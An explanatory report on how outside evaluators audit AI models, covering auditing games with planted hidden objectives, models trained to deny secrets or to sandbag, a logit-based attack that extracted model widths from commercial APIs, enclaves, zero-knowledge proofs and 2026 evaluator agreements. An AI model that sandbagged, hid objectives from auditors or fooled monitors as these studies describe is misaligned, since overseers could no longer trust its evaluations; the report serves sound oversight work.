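In a blind auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, four human teams with different tools looked for an objective planted in a language model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found this objective. Four teams and one model are too few to measure what each kind of access contributes, and a team cannot play again once it knows the answer.

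Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They prepared 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

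With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The three best additional tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6 and 58 per cent. They obtained text from the model in unusual ways, such as making it continue a reply that the tester had begun, and used many varied prompts written by a second AI model. When the agent wrote its own prompts for the same methods, its success rate stayed at about 35 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the second model's prompts.

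Tools that read or changed activations had mixed effects. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models that was relatively easy to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool altered the activations to try to make the model more honest. The model then often reported faults it did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

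Two cases show where these tools succeed and fail. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts through conversation alone. A sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into features people can interpret, raised this to eight, but two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. There, the autoencoder found features for the problems' input and output formats, but the agent saw this clue and still asked generic questions about coding. A better investigator might have used the clue more effectively, so the results reflect the agent's limits as well as those of interpretability.

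Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found black-box methods more effective. They trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying any knowledge of it. In two of three settings, testers uncovered the secret more than 90 per cent of the time using black-box methods that let them write part of the conversation for the model to continue. Reading the activations also helped an AI auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations during the refusal may contain no trace of it.

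Cywiński and colleagues count a method as "black-box" if it only puts tokens in and takes tokens out, even if it needs features that interfaces do not normally offer, such as having the model finish a message on the user's behalf. An inspector with a standard customer account may therefore be unable to use some of the methods that did best. An inspector could ask for such features without asking for the weights, and on this evidence they should be among the first things to request.

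Taylor and colleagues' auditors had less success with black-box methods. A sandbagging model that closely imitated a weaker one made ordinary-looking mistakes, so the auditors found little to notice in its transcripts. Probes trained to recognise deception in the activations correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also raised false alarms over harmless oddities, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the hidden behaviour appeared in the model's replies once the agent asked about the right subject. Access to internals is therefore likely to be more useful when the outputs look innocent than when the auditor mainly needs to find the right question.

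### Training data

Training data can reveal a problem that an auditor would not know to ask about. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that output-only audits missed a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data, however, flagged the examples responsible. The monitor became less precise as those examples became rarer, which would be a serious difficulty with a frontier model's enormous training set.

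An auditor who has already seen a bad behaviour can trace it back to the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two methods. One searches the training data for passages that match the model's output, which shows whether the model was repeating something it had memorised. The other uses gradients to estimate how much each training example influenced the behaviour, and can find influential examples that look nothing like the output. The first requires only the training data and the output, while the second also requires the model's internals, so an auditor who has only the weights can use neither.

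### Reasoning traces and time

There is less experimental evidence about reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues argue that traces help evaluators recognise dangerous patterns of reasoning, but they did not measure how often traces change an evaluator's verdict. Taylor and colleagues could not settle this with their game because they trained their models to underperform directly, without needing to reason about it first. If a model sandbagged as a result of its own reasoning, the trace might reveal its plan, or the model might adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

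In the same game, the auditors ran out of time before they could train any model on a correct solution to the hacking test, and they never trained Yew at all. The later analysis suggests that these two checks would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew. The researchers knew the answers by then, so this is weaker evidence than a success during the game, but it suggests that the auditors had enough access to correct both wrong verdicts but needed more time. Charnock and colleagues expect longer evaluations to reduce false alarms in particular, since evaluators can repeat tests that give surprising results and fix faulty ones.

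Information from the developer can save some of this time. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model well requires settings that developers may have spent weeks or months working out. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model but doesn't have the developer's code and settings may spend much of a short evaluation recreating them.

### Planted and natural behaviours

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the model's flaw themselves. They needed a known answer to score the auditors, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

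Narrow training can leave unusually clear marks in a model's activations. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results from reading activations in one setting. They later realised that the small, specialised training set had biased the activations towards the secret. The advantage shrank after they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the auditor's tools. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training not to confess it. The rate was 22.2 per cent for models that learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group better resembles a future frontier model.

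Taylor and colleagues' models may have been unrealistically hard to catch, because a team set out to fool the auditors. That is a fair test for detecting a dishonest developer, but not necessarily for detecting an unintended fault. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may have restored their models' abilities more easily than it would in a model that began sandbagging on its own.

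*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) combined activations with training data to look for unexpected behaviours in OLMo 2, an open model, without deciding in advance what those behaviours might be. The researchers found a harmful one, "distractor-triggered compliance", and traced it to faulty data from a late stage of training, in which a model learns from people's or other models' preferences between answers. Removing the examples they had identified reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, and removing all the contributions from the problematic source models reduced it by 85 per cent. These reductions are good evidence that the faulty data was a cause. A person still had to judge which of the behaviours found were worrying, and repeating the work on other models will require their developers to release the same kinds of training data and checkpoints.

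## How access can be given without giving the model away

An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a model on their own computers needs a copy of its weights. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model and remove its refusals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, count nation states among the attackers that remote evaluations must withstand.

Developers also have much smaller secrets, such as the model's size or how they prepared its training data, which a competitor might learn from a single sentence. Someone could also misuse the model without stealing anything from the developer. If an evaluator has access to a version without safeguards, anyone who gets the evaluator's password can use it to get answers to dangerous questions.

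Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions private. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, and that model's scores will then mean less. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled channel that allows some operations and prevents copying. This is difficult because the permitted outputs can reveal some of what the channel is meant to protect.

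### How logits reveal a model's width

In the last step of a language model, the chips multiply a list of numbers, the hidden vector, by a fixed table of weights to produce the logits:

z = W · v,

where v is the hidden vector, W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the list of logits. The number of entries in v is the model's width. Width tends to rise with the total number of weights, so it gives a competitor a clue to the model's size. The first Llama models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The list of logits is therefore much longer than the vector that produced it, so the logits cannot vary freely.

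Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1). A token's logit is the first number in its row times the first number in v, plus the second number in its row times the second number in v. Three prompts might give the following.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5, −2 |
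| Second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, −5 |

The third list of logits is exactly twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two lists, because the hidden vector has only two numbers to vary. Someone who sees only the right-hand column can therefore find the width by counting how many lists it takes before each new one is a mixture of earlier ones.

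Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this with real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, extra lists stopped adding anything new after about 2,048 prompts. Computers round their results, so the mixtures are never exact, and the researchers looked for a sharp drop in the amount of new variation. For five of six open models, their estimate differed from the true width by at most one. They could also recover W itself from the same lists, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. In the example above, the attacker could find two numbers for each token that reproduce all the logits, but couldn't tell whether they were the original two.

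The researchers knew of no commercial API that showed all the logits. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. With a large enough bonus, an attacker could push any four tokens into the top five beside a fixed reference token, subtract the bonus, and work out their logits relative to the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave every token's relative logit. Finding the width of OpenAI's small model ada cost about $1, and recovering its last layer cost about $4. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the answers.

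The attack stole only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it further and no immediate practical use for that layer. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs in response. Forbidding customers to combine the bonus with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can work out the logits by adjusting the bonuses and watching which token comes first. Adding noise to the logits would also hinder the attack but make them less useful to researchers. A developer who gives researchers full logits should therefore assume that they can learn the model's width, and decide whether that matters.

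### Research interfaces

A research interface is an API that lets researchers do more with a model than customers can. A researcher sends a request, for example to fine-tune the model on a hundred examples and then run it on a set of prompts. The developer's servers check that the researcher has permission, carry out the request, and return the model's answers. The altered weights never leave the servers. An interface could handle ablations and probes in the same way.

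Hosted access is good for limiting misuse because the developer can record every request and block the dangerous ones. But the developer also sees every test question, and the researcher has to trust that the right model is answering. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text, and cannot tell from it which model produced the answer or whether the company had compressed the weights more than it advertised.

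Researchers can also run only the operations the designers thought of. Adding operations one at a time doesn't guarantee safety. For example, OpenAI's logit bias and log-probabilities each looked harmless but revealed far more in combination.

### Running the researcher's code on the developer's servers

A developer can let researchers send their own programs to the model instead of limiting them to a fixed set of operations. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers can run arbitrary processes on the system without copying its weights. Such a program could read activations, compute gradients or fine-tune the model, and then return only the results.

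OpenMined, a non-profit, develops software called PySyft for this purpose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. The owner of a model or dataset publishes a mock version, which has the same format as the real one but invented contents. The researcher writes and tests a program on the mock version, then submits it with rules about what the program may use, what it may output and when it may run. Staff on the owner's side read the program and the rules. If they approve, the program runs on the real model or dataset and the researcher receives the permitted output.

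*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) includes a case study of OpenMined's tools in use on social media recommendation algorithms. The project was with the Christchurch Call, an initiative New Zealand and France founded after the 2019 attacks on two mosques. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes another project, in which OpenMined worked with the research group EleutherAI to examine a language model's unpublished training data. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. These projects are only weak evidence that a developer would let outsiders run arbitrary programs on a frontier model's weights.

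The main danger is the output, because a program could copy weights into its results. Someone therefore has to check what leaves the server or limit its size. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If each result may contain at most one kilobyte, copying out the whole model would take 16 million results. But a trade secret such as the model's width fits easily into a single result. A size limit therefore protects weights much better than it protects trade secrets, and reviewers have to read the code to catch programs that would leak those secrets.

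The researcher has less protection. The developer's staff read the program and may learn the test method from it. The developer could also run a different program or a different model and send back invented results.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. It also produces evidence of which software it is running, so neither side has to take the other's word for it. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe how an evaluation works:

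1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. Certificates from the manufacturer let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed statement is the attestation.
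4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected. They can do so because the software is public and always produces the same hash when someone rebuilds it.
5. If the hashes match, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results, and shuts down.

A language model needs more than one protected chip. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100, the first GPU that can work as an enclave, protects code and data across the whole chip. But the CPU handles the unencrypted text and the weights before the GPU receives them, so it must be an enclave as well.

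Each side may also want to hide some of its code, since the program that runs the model can reveal how the model is built. The evaluator then can't read the developer's hidden code to check whether it would send the test questions to the developer. PySyft therefore lets hidden code call only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send anything out of the enclave.

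The arrangement still depends on the chip, and its secrecy fails if the signing secrets leak or the manufacturer helps the cloud company cheat. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of the chip's software to check them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also mention attacks that researchers have found against existing enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Running the same audit on several makes of enclave would make the result harder to fake, but a breach of any one of them could then expose the weights.

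### Enclave pilots and what they cost

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tried out an evaluation in an H100 enclave, using only public material: GPT-2 as the model and five rows of a biology dataset as the test. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the program took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reading and approving code during a call. At that rate, an auditor who wanted to try a hundred ideas in turn would need about 47 hours.

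The first pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested it on unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) acknowledges that the secrecy of outside test prompts had previously depended on contracts and promises not to keep logs.

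The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so a company that might have had an interest in seeing the questions also controlled the machines. The enclave is supposed to protect against this, but the testers still had to trust the chip makers and rely on the chips having no exploitable flaws. A cloud company with no stake in the result would have been a safer host.

Hiding the tester's questions from the developer also makes misuse harder to notice. The design reduces this risk by releasing only aggregate scores, so dangerous answers stay inside the enclave. But the tester then can't read the answers behind a surprising score.

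Trask, Messing and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, a figure they took from a 2023 publication and did not measure in the pilot. Schnabl and colleagues did measure overhead, but on less suitable hardware, testing Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave that could not use a GPU.

| | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
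| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the difference. At these speeds, producing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. The researchers also had to compress the model's weights to fit it into the enclave, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59 per cent to 51. They expect a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected computing. That is far from 5 per cent, and neither figure comes from a full audit of a large model. The 2026 pilot used a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips working together, and the traffic between those chips could also leak information.

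Schnabl and colleagues also addressed the problem of models changing after an audit. Their enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. It also signs each reply, so the customer knows that the audited model produced it.

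### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that a secret model scored 80 per cent on a test, without anyone having to trust a chip maker. First, the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. The auditor then supplies the test. The developer runs the model, announces the score, and computes a proof that the committed weights produce it. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

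Software translates every step of the model's arithmetic into equations between whole numbers. For instance, to prove that 17 divided by 5 gives 3 when rounded down, the developer supplies the remainder, 2, and shows that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 and that the remainder is at least zero and smaller than 5. The software encodes all these equations as polynomials. If any equation is false, its two sides are different polynomials, which have the same value at relatively few points, so a check at a random point will almost certainly expose the error. Additional randomness hides the numbers themselves.

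Checking a cryptographic proof about a model is quick, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that produces such proofs for small image classifiers and recommender systems. Proving how highly a recommender ranked a particular film cost $0.42 with a margin of error of 5 per cent, and $10.59 with a margin of 1 per cent. Proving whether about a thousand training images resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. ZkAudit can also prove that the weights came from training on a particular hidden dataset, but it reveals the model's architecture. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching such proofs to the benchmark scores that developers publish.

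Later systems can handle language models. The table's figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for the other two come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Speed of proving | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
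| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to perform it. A thousand tests of 4,096 tokens would take one GPU about 26 hours and cost about $64. That is affordable, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a closed model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI* offers a method that produces proofs in milliseconds, but the proofs include some of the weights.

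FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, does hide the weights. By default it proves only the token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens, which would suit multiple-choice questions. A thousand such questions would take about two and a half hours at the speed in the table. These figures come from the developer of a competing system, although Solberg credits FlashProve with several advantages over Sable.

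Both systems prove facts about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version does not always behave like the original. Its preferred next token differed from the original's 14 per cent of the time on a standard text with Sable, and in about 7 to 9 per cent of cases with FlashProve. An auditor would need to know that the company serves the whole-number version, or test how much the two versions differ on the behaviour in question.

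A correct proof can also certify a misleading score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer who knows the test data before committing to a model can construct training data that makes the model do well on that test and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model passed an audit that required 99 per cent accuracy, then scored about 30 per cent on new examples of the same kind. The proof was sound, because the model had achieved the required accuracy on the test. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published audit schemes to be at least partly open to this attack.

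One solution is to make the developer commit to the model first, and only then draw new test data that is independent of the model and its training. The developer usually has to see the questions to run them, so the auditor can't safely reuse them on the developer's next model. A government with a few hundred carefully written questions about weapons would use them up quickly. An enclave is better for such a test because it can keep the questions secret.

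### Supervised work on the developer's premises

An evaluator can also work on the developer's premises, using the developer's own machines under supervision. The evaluator can inspect logs and the model's internals, question the staff, and leave with only the notes that the developer has cleared. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell described this as "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". The six-day investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 was of this kind, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting outside evaluators.

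The main advantage of working on site is that the evaluator can follow a clue as soon as it appears, without asking two organisations to approve a new program. The evaluator also doesn't need to specify the investigation in advance, which a zero-knowledge proof would require. Supervision stops people from copying files, but they can still remember what they saw, so protecting trade secrets small enough to remember depends on confidentiality agreements. Working on site also lets the developer watch the evaluator's methods and decide what may leave the building.

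The table compares the five arrangements. "Test questions" refers to keeping them secret from the developer.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Research it permits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Weights, if combinations of outputs don't leak them; not test questions | Behavioural tests, fine-tuning, and whatever other operations the designers include | Commercial APIs already offer parts of it |
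| Researcher's code on the developer's servers | Weights, if staff check programs and outputs; not test questions | Almost any, one approved program at a time | Projects on recommendation algorithms and training data |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions, if the chips are sound | Programs that both sides have approved, with agreed outputs | Pilot with a smaller commercial model on one GPU |
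| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, but often not the architecture; usually not test questions | Calculations specified in advance, such as a benchmark score | Research systems, the largest tested on an open model with 401 billion weights |
| Supervised work on site | Weights, against copying; smaller secrets only by agreement; not test questions | Almost any, including open-ended investigation and interviews | In use for short investigations |

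## What access outside evaluators and regulators now get

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of how little time outside evaluators get. They divide access into three parts: the model, information about it (including its training data, its safeguards, and the results of the company's own tests), and time. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

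A shortage in one part of an evaluator's access limits the whole evaluation, even if the company is generous with other parts. For example, an evaluator may be allowed to fine-tune a model but have too little time to find the right settings.

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. The Code accepts three standards of what is appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". It doesn't describe what an evaluator would receive under any of them. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to one of the standards.

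| Level | Model access | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

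The matching is Charnock and colleagues' own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. Under their reading, a company could give evaluators only black-box access and very little information about the model and still be following "best practice". Evaluators often got roughly that when the paper appeared in January 2026. A regulator who wanted more would have to state which standard applies to which models.

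Another standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires that evaluators get enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are examining. This fits the finding that different kinds of research need different access, but the company and the evaluator still have to agree on what is enough.

Charnock and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of wider access for developers. An evaluator who has studied a model's safety classifiers knows where they are weak, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Other industries handle such problems with accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms for sensitive documents, and a single employee who deals with the auditors. Charnock and colleagues think these measures would probably work for AI companies too, but they base this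 on practice in other industries and have not tested the measures.

### What governments can require

The Code covers evaluators whom a company invites. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation, either itself or through experts it appoints. The Act's wording on access is broad enough to include any of the three levels, so the Commission will have to decide how much access to request in each case.

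Several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and each company chooses its evaluators and negotiates terms with them.

A state can also sue a company. A lawsuit can force the company to produce documents, but only those relevant to the case, and it usually comes after the alleged harm. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

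The British and American government institutes that test models have worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff received early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. They found two new security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

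The account comes from OpenAI, which presents it as a success for cooperation. But CAISI did report faults that OpenAI had missed. It first concluded that they didn't matter, and needed a second round of analysis to see that they did. An evaluator with only a few days might have stopped at the first conclusion.

### Testing under confidentiality agreements

METR's first work on GPT-4 and Claude gave the public very little assurance. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, these were informal pilots or research collaborations, and METR should not be considered to have audited either model. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. The companies also made no formal commitment to consider the results when deciding how to release the models.

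By June 2026, access was much better. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered questions about the main risks. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this was still black-box access to the model, but with more information than a customer gets. METR disclosed at the start of its account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication.

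A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities both times. The results were published in March and October 2026.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reported that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

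Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

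METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- Third-tier evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

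SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

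Employee-like access doesn't fit neatly into Charnock and colleagues' levels. The METR team can probably learn far more about Anthropic's practices and decisions than an evaluator who receives only a copy of the weights. But white-box research usually requires knowledge of the architecture, which Anthropic keeps private. An evaluator may be able to investigate an incident without that knowledge, but would probably need it to study how the model produces its answers.

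### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, described in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are to assess particular safety questions. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, is to analyse the internals of models during training. The table combines details from Transluce's announcement with passages from OpenAI's post that the newsletter thezvi quotes.

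| Evaluator | What it will examine | What OpenAI will open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour, some staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records from that run |
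| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected tests and transcripts, documents arguing that the models are safe |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor training and debug unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, without a more exact public description |

The METR assessment falls furthest short of what the evaluator wanted. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but it will not learn under the agreement whether other runs had similar problems. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

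Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions of access. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They can request more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This is useful because readers can otherwise rarely tell whether an evaluator looked and found nothing or never had the chance to look.

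Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may state publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which the public has no other way to examine. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

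Apollo has six people and four months for the work, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who are mistaken, but it also gives the company some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

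### The dispute over publication

These terms followed a month of hard bargaining. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had begun to change by 8 October.

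Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

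The companies have some reason to worry. Evaluators working inside a company could take what they learn to a rival, and the negotiators discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring them from serving at two companies at once. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), it tests and audits its security at least once a year and escalates security alerts that remain unresolved for 12 hours.

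Stronger security does not remove the conflict between confidentiality and disclosure, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model more likely to deceive its users. The name of the method might be the most valuable secret in the report, but without it other developers would not know what to avoid. If evaluators have the right to announce that a redaction has weakened the evidence, they can warn readers to be cautious, but readers still can't check the conclusion.

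On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would be open about redactions and limits on access. METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic's arrangement, announced the next day, meets several of these requests, but under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to.

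### Who picks the evaluators and who pays

Both companies choose who examines them. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company rejected someone for being careless or for being difficult.

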